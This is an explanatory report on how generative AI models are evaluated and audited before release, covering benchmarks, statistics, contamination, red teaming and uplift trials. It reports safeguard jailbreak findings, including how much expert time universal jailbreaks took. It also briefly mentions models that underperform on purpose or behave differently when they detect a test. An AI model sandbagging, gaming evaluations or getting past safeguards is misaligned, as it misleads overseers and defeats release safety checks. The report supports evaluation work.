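# Audits and Evaluations in Release Decisions for Large Generative AI Models

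## Models, releases, evaluations and audits: the basic terms

Companies that build large generative AI models test them before release, and outside organisations also test some of them. Some outsiders also examine the company's records, security and decision-making. The findings affect whether the company releases a model, to whom and with what limits. Customers, insurers and regulators also want the findings to help them decide how far to trust the model.

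People in the field often use "evaluation" and "auditing" interchangeably for this work. But a test score and an opinion on a company's conduct are different kinds of evidence, and a reader who mistakes one for the other will expect too much of it.

### Models, products and companies

A generative model produces content, such as text, images, audio, video or computer code. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, distinguish this term from "foundation model", which means a model that other people adapt for many tasks. The most advanced systems are both. A model is multimodal if it takes in or produces more than one kind of content. GPT-4, which accepts images as well as text, is both multimodal and generative, while CLIP, an older model that matches pictures to captions, is multimodal but not generative.

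Developers usually build a large generative AI model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from a very large body of material, much of it from the internet, which sets the values of its parameters, or weights. Developers then adapt the model with a smaller set of examples or with people's ratings of its answers. At any point they can save the weights as a file, called a checkpoint, which anyone who has it can copy.

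Users rarely interact with a model directly. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as its trained parameters and architecture (the arrangement of computations that use those parameters), and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, a model likewise becomes a system only when someone adds components such as a user interface. The European Commission counts AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with some independence, as systems because they usually have an interface.

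Courts and regulators have had to apply this distinction. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the application's developers rather than the underlying model because components around the model had elicited the behaviour. Italy's data protection authority faced a harder case in 2023, when it banned ChatGPT over the personal data OpenAI had used to train the model. Service resumed after OpenAI added disclosures, which changed the product, but the personal data may have stayed in the model.

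A chat product may have a content filter between the model and the user. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that such hidden layers can skew a user's impression of how the model performs. If the product refuses a dangerous request, an outside tester can't tell whether the model would have refused without the filter. This matters a great deal if the weights leak, because people could then run the model without the filter.

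Tests of the model and the product do not examine the company. Prompting a model cannot establish whether an intruder could steal its weights, whether staff already use a more capable model internally, or whether managers press the safety team to sign off early. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of studying one component in isolation and treating the result as a judgement on the overall risk.

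### Release options

The usual scheme for describing releases comes from Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) examines generative systems from 2018 to 2022 and sets out six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface (API), downloadable and fully open. An API lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Outsiders can download the weights at both of the last two levels, and at the fully open level the developer also publishes everything else, such as the training data. These two levels share a row in the table here.

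| Option | What outsiders get | Examples, as first released | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing, or an announcement | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher | Yes |
| Selected testers or staged release | Access for a chosen group, or in steps | GPT-2 | Only while the weights stay on the developer's servers |
| Public product | A web page or app | ChatGPT, Midjourney | Yes |
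| Programming interface | Requests from software, sometimes further training | GPT-3 | Yes |
| Open weights | The weights, sometimes with data and code | Meta's OPT-175B, BLOOM | No |

Developers decide who can use a model separately from how those users access it. A developer can limit either a hosted model or a download to approved users, but the limit is much weaker for a download because approved users can pass the file on. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model first and release the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

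Developers can't recall weights once they are public. The Partnership on AI warns in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* that the original developer will in effect be unable to shut down systems that others build on the weights. The developer also can no longer see how people use the model, and users can disable safety controls more easily. By contrast, a developer can stop further use of a hosted model by closing the service, though users keep whatever they have already generated.

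Even after a model's weights are published, not everyone can run it, at least at first. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between what is available and what people can use. In early 2025 they estimated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally, even at reduced numerical precision, took at least eight specialised processors costing about $200,000 in total. A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 could run on a personal computer. Cost therefore gives some protection against misuse of the largest open models, but the release is permanent, and that protection could weaken if hardware prices fall or others find better ways to compress the model.

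### Evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues offer the clearest definitions. An evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses properties of a model, a system or the organisation that operates it. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. An assessment is any work, however informal, that involves evaluation, verification or both. An audit is a more demanding assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and gives others assurance that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards.

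A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. TruthfulQA, for example, has 817 questions across 38 subject areas and measures the percentage of a model's answers that are truthful. If a company runs it on a new model and announces a score of 80 per cent, that run is an evaluation. If a university group then repeats the run and also gets 80 per cent, it has verified the company's claim.

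To audit the claim, a qualified party would have to go beyond repeating the run and establish which checkpoint the company tested, what prompts and scoring rules it used, whether it left out worse results, and whether the model on sale is the one that received the score. Most of that evidence is in the company's records. The auditor would then state a conclusion that other people could rely on.

Even a favourable conclusion might be of little use to a hospital or a law firm. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) points out that a strong result on TruthfulQA does not imply that a model will be truthful in a specialised field. The announced score can be accurate even if the test is a poor measure of what the buyer cares about, which is a failure of construct validity. A company can also make claims so modest that they are bound to be true, such as that it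 "thought about safety" before launch. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to judge companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own claims.

Other writers draw the boundary elsewhere. Mökander and colleagues define auditing as a systematic and independent process of gathering and weighing evidence about an entity's actions or properties and reporting the results to those concerned. A careful round of independent benchmark tests would count as an audit under this definition. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) is stricter, requiring that the auditor have formal access to the system and that the audit end in a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail. The stricter definition excludes much valuable work by journalists and academics who have exposed faults from outside, but it has the advantage of distinguishing audits from other tests.

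### Who does the checking, and what they can see

A developer carries out a first-party evaluation or audit on itself. A third party is an organisation independent of the developer. The distinction causes a good deal of confusion, mostly about contracts.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji and colleagues, 2022) defines a second-party audit as one done by a contractual counterparty, such as a public agency buying an AI product, or by someone the counterparty hires. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) instead classes the developer's own contractors, including the big accounting firms, as second parties, and reserves "third party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. A testing firm hired by a developer is a second party under this strict definition but can be called a third party under a looser one. A company that reports "third-party testing" could be using either definition,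 so it helps to find out which.

Independence is of limited use to a tester who can't see much. Brundage and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model:

- With black-box access, evaluators send inputs to the model and observe its outputs. Most current third-party evaluations work this way.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside. Evaluators might see the chain of thought, which is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, or the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities when it chooses its next piece of output.
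- White-box access opens up the weights, the architecture, the training data and all internal components, including activations, the values that the network computes as it processes an input.

The version that evaluators receive also matters. Testing a production version, which has all its safeguards in place, shows what ordinary users will encounter. Refusals make it harder to test what the model is able to do, so a developer can instead supply a version with minimal safeguards for that purpose. Even an auditor who has the model's weights may have no access to the organisation itself, including records such as the minutes of the meeting that approved the release.

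### The three layers of audit

Early audits of AI systems could start from the system's purpose. Someone auditing software that reads radiology images, for example, can check how well it reads them and whom its mistakes harm. A general-purpose model has no single purpose. One company trains it, many others build on it for uses ranging from spell-checking to programming, and the developer has only limited information about those uses in advance. Testing the model for one intended use would leave the others unexamined.

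Mökander and colleagues describe two ways to examine such a model anyway. Auditors can look at properties that don't depend on a use, such as whether the training data are complete and consistent, although this is expensive and technically difficult with very large datasets. Or they can test the model on many possible uses and combine the weighted results. Mökander and colleagues think the second approach is more promising. But its result depends on which uses and weights the auditors choose, and two competent auditors could reasonably choose differently.

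Mökander and colleagues propose three layers of audit because a model audit can't settle everything. Governance audits examine the developer. The auditors review its management structures and quality controls, check that it has documented its design choices, training data and tests, and map who is responsible for what. For this they need access to staff, facilities and internal documents. Mökander and colleagues call this white-box auditing too, using the term more broadly than it is used above. Management receives the full report. Regulators and companies that build on the model may receive parts of it, including the uses that the developer intends and forbids.

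Model audits take place after pre-training and before release. The auditors need the model and its training data, and they test at least four things: performance on a range of tasks, robustness to unexpected inputs, how hard it is to extract training data, and truthfulness. They report the model's limitations to the developer, to inform redesign, and to the people who build applications. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar's 2024 version of the scheme also covers models that generate other media, and mentions that researchers have recovered memorised training images from image models.

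Application audits examine a particular product. Auditors assess whether its purpose is lawful and fits the uses that the developer allows, a check that depends on the output of the other two layers. They also track the product's effects on users and the environment, before and after launch. Black-box access is often enough. Logs of these effects go back to the developer, which should use them to revise the model and its documentation. Governance auditors check that the developer has a procedure for doing so.

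The layers depend on each other. For example, a model audit can uncover skewed training data, but what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the setting and jurisdiction, so auditors can only judge it in an actual application, such as hiring. The scheme is most fragile where one audit feeds into another, because an application auditor who relies on a poor model report will carry its errors forward. Mökander and colleagues leave open who should conduct each audit, and they assume that the developer will actively cooperate.

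### From finished models to training and internal use

The scheme places model audits between pre-training and release. That made sense when release was the moment at which a model began to matter, and the point at which testers come in has since moved in both directions:

- In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first. It studied the model internally and with outside partners while the larger versions waited.
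- In 2023 Mökander and colleagues proposed independent model audits before every release, with continuous monitoring of the applications afterwards.
- By January 2026 two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had tested models before deployment and found safety problems that developers then addressed before release, according to Brundage and colleagues.
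- In the same month Brundage and colleagues proposed that audits should cover development and internal use as well. Auditors would return after major training runs, releases and serious incidents, and could compare checkpoints to see how a model's abilities change during training. Automated monitoring would run in between, because a finding can become misleading within days or weeks of a change to the system. Their case for looking inside the company is that a developer may use its most dangerous systems only internally, where tests of public products would never reach them.

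## Benchmarks and other automated tests

Automated tests are usually the easiest way to collect evidence about a model. Software sends the model a set of inputs and grades the outputs, so a developer can repeat the tests on every new checkpoint. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on these tests in January 2026. According to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the notice that accompanied the draft, automated tests may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but they can't meet every objective of an evaluation.

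### Building and running a test

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its chatbot will write malicious software on request. The steps below mostly follow *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide written for third-party evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The guide covers tests of ability but not tests of refusal, though the same steps work for both.

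1. The evaluators choose a property and define it. "Safe" is too vague. "Declines to write working malicious software when a user asks for it in one English message" is something they can count.
2. They write test items or sample them from an existing source, such as old exams, public code or logs of real requests. In this example an item is a request for malicious software, and the set should include many kinds of request in many wordings.
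3. They fix the prompt and settings and record them. The settings include how random the outputs are, how much reasoning the model may do before it answers, and whether filters and other safeguards are on.
4. They run the model several times on each item, because the same request can produce a refusal on one run and a working program on the next.
5. They grade each output. A multiple-choice test needs only an answer key, and a coding test can run the code. For refusals, evaluators can use a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) or give a second language model a written marking scheme.
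6. They report a rate, such as failures per thousand requests, with its margin of error.

Many of these choices affect the result. Two companies can serve the same model with different limits on input length, or at different numerical precision, and it may perform worse on one service than the other. Outputs can vary between runs even with the randomness setting at zero.

Evaluators also often adjust their prompts to improve a model's performance. If they do this on the same items they report, the score will partly reflect how well the prompt fits those items. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rough guide, it suggests tuning on 70 to 80 per cent of the items and keeping the rest for the final run. A benchmark of 400 items would then leave only about 100 for the reported score.

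How evaluators combine repeated runs depends on what they want to know. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in ten, its average score is 10 per cent, but its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 65 per cent. The average is more useful to someone buying a coding assistant, while the chance of at least one success matters more when testing for a dangerous ability, because an attacker can keep trying.

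Free-text answers are hard to grade because two answers can mean the same thing in different words, and the best software for recognising this is itself a language model. The choice of grading model can change which tested model ranks first, so evaluators should compare the grader's marks with people's marks on a representative sample. Evaluators can also be tempted to test whatever software can easily mark, but a model's effects on jobs or public debate have no answer key. Images, audio and video need different graders.

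FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how much a full protocol has to specify. The prompt in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lets the model run Python code and use up to a million tokens, the small units of text that models process. Once it has used 660,000 tokens, the model must submit an answer in its next message. The answer is a short program that has to finish within 30 seconds, and it earns one point or none. A developer that allowed more tokens or attempts could report a higher score for the same model.

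### How precise a score is

If a model answers 320 of 400 independent questions correctly, it scores 80 per cent. The standard error, which measures how far such a score typically falls from the true rate, is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400, or 2 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, from roughly 76 to 84 per cent, so a second model that scored 83 per cent might be no better. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions. With only 100 questions, the interval would run from about 72 to 88 per cent.

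Published benchmark comparisons often don't account for statistical uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Evaluators who calculate an interval also have to decide which kind of accuracy it describes. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Someone deciding on a release nearly always cares about generalised accuracy, because it covers questions that were not in the test. The interval of 76 to 84 per cent is for generalised accuracy. Running the model many more times on the same 400 questions can measure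 its benchmark accuracy almost exactly, but it reduces uncertainty about generalised accuracy much less because the 400 questions are still only a sample. NIST points out that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

Safety tests often produce no failures, which sets an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't show that it is zero. Suppose a chatbot refuses all 3,000 requests for malicious software in a test. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.001. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the test therefore can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 failures in a million similar requests. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to one in a million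 would take about three million trials without a failure.

Both calculations assume that the trials are independent. An evaluator could reach 3,000 trials by sending 300 requests ten times each, but a model that reliably refuses one request may reliably comply with another that was not in the test. In the worst case, every repeat of a request gives the same outcome, so the evaluator has only 300 useful trials and the limit rises to 1 per cent. Some tests produce much more variation between repeats than others. NIST found that a group of models averaged about 83 per cent both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical statements were valid, but answered each table question more consistently across repeats.

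The step from 3,000 test requests to a million real ones also assumes that the test requests resemble what users will send. Several things can break this assumption:

- Users write in other languages, attach files and continue conversations for dozens of turns, while many tests send one short message.
- People who want malicious software don't send random requests. They reword a refused request until something works and then share the wording.
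- The developer may change the model, its standing instructions or its filters after the test.
- The model may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test.

Larger samples do not fix these problems. An evaluator learns very little about requests in Swahili from three million requests in English. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI systems, says it is very difficult to make sure that results mean much outside the test settings. He also thinks that findings can be very meaningful.

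### Whether the test measures the right thing

Even a precise score lacks construct validity if it is poor evidence for the claim it is used to support. For the chatbot, evaluators could count refusals quickly by searching the outputs for phrases such as "I can't help with that". A model that apologises and then writes the program anyway would pass. Unless the evaluators add a matching set of harmless requests, a model that refuses every request about computer security would also get a perfect score, even though it would refuse people trying to protect their own systems.

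Bean and colleagues looked for this sort of gap between test and claim. They searched articles from six leading conferences, most of them published between 2020 and 2024, and 29 experts read the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Most authors (78.2 per cent) defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. More than a quarter drew at least some items from sources chosen for convenience, which can distort results in ways that are easy to miss. For example, exams that forbid calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score on their questions does not predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

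Only 53.4 per cent of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure. If anything, this figure is too high, because authors simply arguing that their design captured users' intentions could count as evidence.

GSM8K, one of the better benchmarks in the field, consists of word problems in primary-school mathematics, and a grader checks whether the final answer matches the key exactly. A model needs reading comprehension, reasoning and arithmetic to solve them, so you can't tell from a wrong answer which of these was missing. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of primary-school mathematics but are more doubtful of it as a measure of logical reasoning. They also cite later work in which models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because some had seen the original questions in training.

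The review's percentages are approximate, since agreement between reviewers was moderate on the 46 articles that two people read (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). That disagreement is unlikely to explain the basic finding that authors often fail to connect the test to the claim. The review may also miss benchmarks that companies built and released without peer review, and companies use their own tests in system cards, the reports they publish on a new model's tests, risks and safeguards.

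### Leaked answers and faulty items

Contamination means that a model was trained on the test questions or answers, so its score reflects memory as well as ability. Benchmarks can also have faulty items, where the answer key is wrong or the grader rejects correct answers. In 2026 OpenAI and Epoch AI published audits of three widely watched benchmarks and found many faults in each.

| Benchmark | What the auditors checked | Share they found faulty |
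|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, which an OpenAI model often failed | 59.4% of the 138 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 public tasks by automated filter, then 286 suspect ones in depth | 27.4% (AI agents with a researcher) or 34.1% (engineers) of the 731 |
| FrontierMath | The full set of 350 problems | 42% |

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code and has to write a fix that passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each task to remove faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports faults that this review missed. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. In 35.5 per cent of these, the hidden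 tests required details that the task never mentioned. One required a function with the exact name "get_annotation", so a correct fix with another name would fail. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the task did not describe. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

The figure of 59.4 per cent covers only the tasks OpenAI picked as most likely to be faulty, not the whole benchmark. Even so, at least 82 or so of the 500 tasks, or 16 per cent, are faulty, so a model without inside knowledge should struggle to score much above 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so the remaining tasks that looked difficult were largely faulty.

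Some models had prior knowledge of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the task didn't specify and correctly guessed which software version had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorized. All three reproduced parts of the original fixes or descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

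OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. It then audited SWE-bench Pro too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If so, when a model passes 80 per cent of the tasks, at least 10 percentage points of its score must come from broken ones. This is partly because weak tests can accept incomplete fixes. The true share of broken tasks could be higher, because the in-depth review covered only tasks flagged by a filter.

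After mathematicians rechecked a random sample of FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI reported that about 1 in 20 had errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, after people had checked the results, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. The earlier expert spot check had missed most of the errors. It is reasonable to suspect that other difficult benchmarks, which nobody has reviewed in this way, contain a similar number of errors.

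Keeping the questions secret is the obvious defence against contamination. In 2026 NIST launched a testing programme that uses data the developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faults in the questions, and all but a handful of FrontierMath's problems are private. Some developers may still have access to a private test. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

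### What developers disclose

A reader needs a lot of information to judge whether a test has any of these problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories: the threat the test relates to, how the evaluators built and graded it, how they drew out the model's ability, how the model performed, what they compared it with, and how they interpreted the results.

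Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria, treating alternatives, such as the separate questions for human and automated graders, as a single criterion. Each of 8 criteria was fully met by at least one report, and each of another 8 was partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining 7.

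Individual tests were documented less fully than these totals suggest. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. For their best-documented tests, Anthropic's report reached 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's reached 5 of 19.

All three companies left out sample questions, a full description of how they elicited the model's ability, and a statement of what results would have changed their conclusion. Anthropic's report, for example, included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. Without a sample, a reader can't tell whether answering them required factual knowledge or planning. A score of 80 per cent on 33 questions would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

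Omissions like these can change how readers interpret a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, which suggests no progress. When the test's creators later ran the harder version they recommend, in which the model has to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

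The comparison covers only three reports from spring 2025, all published before the standard existed, and its authors also helped write the standard. They chose reports that were among the most detailed of the time, so the rest of the industry was probably worse. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, and the companies could object. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. But in September 2026, NPR found that system cards could still give little detail on how companies had reached their results.

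### What a result allows someone to say about a release

If this version of the chatbot, with its filters on, complied with none of the 3,000 independent requests of a stated kind in the malicious-software test, the developer could report that its failure rate on similar requests is probably below 0.1 per cent, but not that it will never write malicious software. Whether 0.1 per cent is acceptable depends on how many such requests the developer expects and how much harm one failure could do.

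A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one. If a person checks the output and finds working malicious software, the tested version of the model can produce it, even if it refused every other request. The developer can retrain the model and test it again, but needs to use new requests because the model may have learned to refuse only the old ones.

Tests of dangerous abilities are harder to interpret because a high score is the worrying result. A high score on sound, unleaked questions shows that the model can answer them, but a low score may come as easily from a poor prompt, graders that fail correct answers or a model that underperforms on purpose as from a lack of ability. Faulty graders like those in SWE-bench Verified make a model look less capable than it is, which is more dangerous than overestimating it if the company uses the score to decide whether it needs stronger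 safeguards. OpenAI uses coding benchmarks this way under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks.

Companies can treat a score below that of human experts as a reason to rule out a dangerous ability, if they have seriously tried to elicit it. This argument no longer worked for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored at or above expert level on all six tests. But these scores don't establish that a beginner could make a weapon with the model's help, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. To find that out, researchers have to watch people try comparable tasks with and without the model.

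## Red teaming and controlled trials with people

An uplift trial compares people working with and without a model to measure uplift, or how much better they do a task with the model's help. These trials are too slow and costly to run for every risk. In red teaming, which takes days or weeks, people search for harmful or unwanted model behaviour rather than measure uplift.

### How a red-teaming exercise runs

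Suppose a developer worries that criminals will use its chatbot for investment fraud. The red team first needs to specify who the attacker is, what they already know, how much time and money they have, and what output would count as a success. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes two ways to proceed. In scenario-based probing, testers set out the steps of a particular crime in advance and check how far the model helps with each one. In goal-based probing, they start with a broad aim, such as "make a lot of money", and explore how far the model can get towards it.

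The developer then has to choose the testers. A former fraud investigator can tell whether a sales script would fool anyone, while a specialist in attacking models is better at getting past refusals. Models that handle images or speech require other skills. The testers also need to know whether their version has its safeguards on.

Testers should log every input and output, the model version, the settings and the time they spend. Failed attempts matter as much as successes because they show how hard the team tried. Afterwards, testers rate the severity of each finding. A new and convincing script is more serious than one a criminal could find with a web search, and an attack that works on many requests is more serious than one that worked once.

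The developer then repairs the fault and the testers try again. As with automated tests, they need to repeat the original attack and also try new requests, including harmless ones that the repair might have blocked by mistake. In The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, says that companies try to fix what his team finds and report back.

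The institute initially planned to save this work for the cases that most needed it. Automated tests would take a few days. If they showed a worrying jump in ability, testers would spend one to two weeks attacking the model manually and examining individual successes and failures more closely. Full expert red teaming, sometimes with an uplift trial, would follow only if those results were also concerning, and could take several weeks. The institute did not know how often the quicker tests would miss a danger that the longer ones would have found.

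### What a red team's result means

A working fraud script proves that the chatbot can fail but is poor evidence of how often it does. Red teamers choose the requests most likely to succeed and learn from each refusal, and the institute usually tests each scenario only once. If an expert succeeds on the 400th attempt, that doesn't mean the chatbot fails once in every 400 attempts, because the last attempt was much better than the first.

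Large attack campaigns have the same limitation. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, 1.8 million attempts against 22 anonymised models produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. That is about 3.4 per cent of attempts, all by people trying to break the models. The rate would be far too high for ordinary users and could be too low for a determined expert.

A red-teaming exercise that finds no failures is harder to interpret than one that finds some. Suppose that each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a certain failure, independently of the others. The chance that none of 1,000 attempts produces it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of seeing it at least once is about 63 per cent. A team that makes only 100 attempts has a less than 10 per cent chance of seeing it, so the developer would learn almost nothing from that team's clean report.

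Real attempts aren't independent, so the number of attempts can be misleading. A skilled team that adapts may find the failure much sooner than the formula predicts, while 1,000 versions of one bad idea are effectively a single attempt. Readers therefore need to know who the testers were, what access they had and how long they worked.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks for most of this information. If a company claims that its safeguards resist experts, the testers should use the strongest credible attack within a stated budget, and report that budget and the exact safeguards they tested. Weak attacks would support only a narrower claim about simple misuse. OpenAI also warns that too large a budget could make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is. That is reasonable if the threat is a lone amateur, but OpenAI is one of the companies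 under test, so it's better if the testers decide who the realistic attacker is before anyone sees the results.

### How long safeguards withstand experts

The UK AI Security Institute often reports how much expert time it takes to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets past a system's safeguards across a range of malicious requests. By December 2025, when its *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out, the institute had found one for every system it had tested. Under these attacks, the systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would have.

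The time needed to get past safeguards has risen sharply for some systems. The institute compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. The earlier model took 10 minutes of expert time and the later one more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. Part of that gap arose because the expert used an already public weakness against the first model but had to develop a new attack for the second. If someone published the new attack, the next person might need only minutes, at least until the developer blocked it.

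Even so, seven hours is a real improvement on the institute's earlier results. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that in May 2024 four widely used models gave harmful responses in 90 to 100 per cent of cases when researchers tried the same fairly simple attacks five times in a row.

Biology is among the best-defended subjects, and the institute found much less progress in other subjects. Basic, publicly available attacks still worked on some recent systems, and open-weight models were particularly hard to protect. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack. Across the models in one public competition, ability on a standard science benchmark explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute thinks resistance depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into defences.

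In a more recent test, in 2026, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Outsiders therefore have no independent evidence that the updates fixed the fault. The six hours can't be compared directly with the seven in the biology test, because the subject, the model and the attack were all different.

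The institute's test checks whether the model complies with a request, so none of these times measures the harm that would follow. A model can comply but give a wrong answer, or a correct one that a beginner can't use.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

An uplift trial tests whether a model's answers would help an attacker. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker they are worried about and randomly assign them to work with or without the model, so the groups should differ in skill and motivation only by chance. The group without the model normally keeps internet access, since a real attacker would have it. Both groups attempt the same task, which needs a measurable end point. Scorers should not know who had the model. For a dangerous subject, the task also has to be a harmless substitute that requires similar skills.

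*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block dangerous requests.

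The participants worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main end point was completing a core sequence of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. These tasks imitate much of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Two couriers collected the samples, and staff measured them in mixed batches without knowing which group each sample came from.

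Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −10 to +7 points by Newcombe's method. The usual formula, based on a standard error of about 3.8 points, gives a similar interval of roughly −9 to +6 but is unreliable with so few successes.

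The trial therefore couldn't exclude a 7-point rise that would double the share of beginners who finish, from 6.6 to more than 13 per cent, or a harmful effect on their work. It could exclude the 22-point rise that the researchers had planned for, from 18.8 to 40.4 per cent, and the 15-point rise that a panel of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted.

But those expected rises were large mainly because everyone had overestimated how many people would succeed without a model. As ratios, both were slightly more than a doubling, and the trial's 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The ratio may be more useful for a risk assessment, because it shows how many more people in a large population could complete the work. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with success this rare, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

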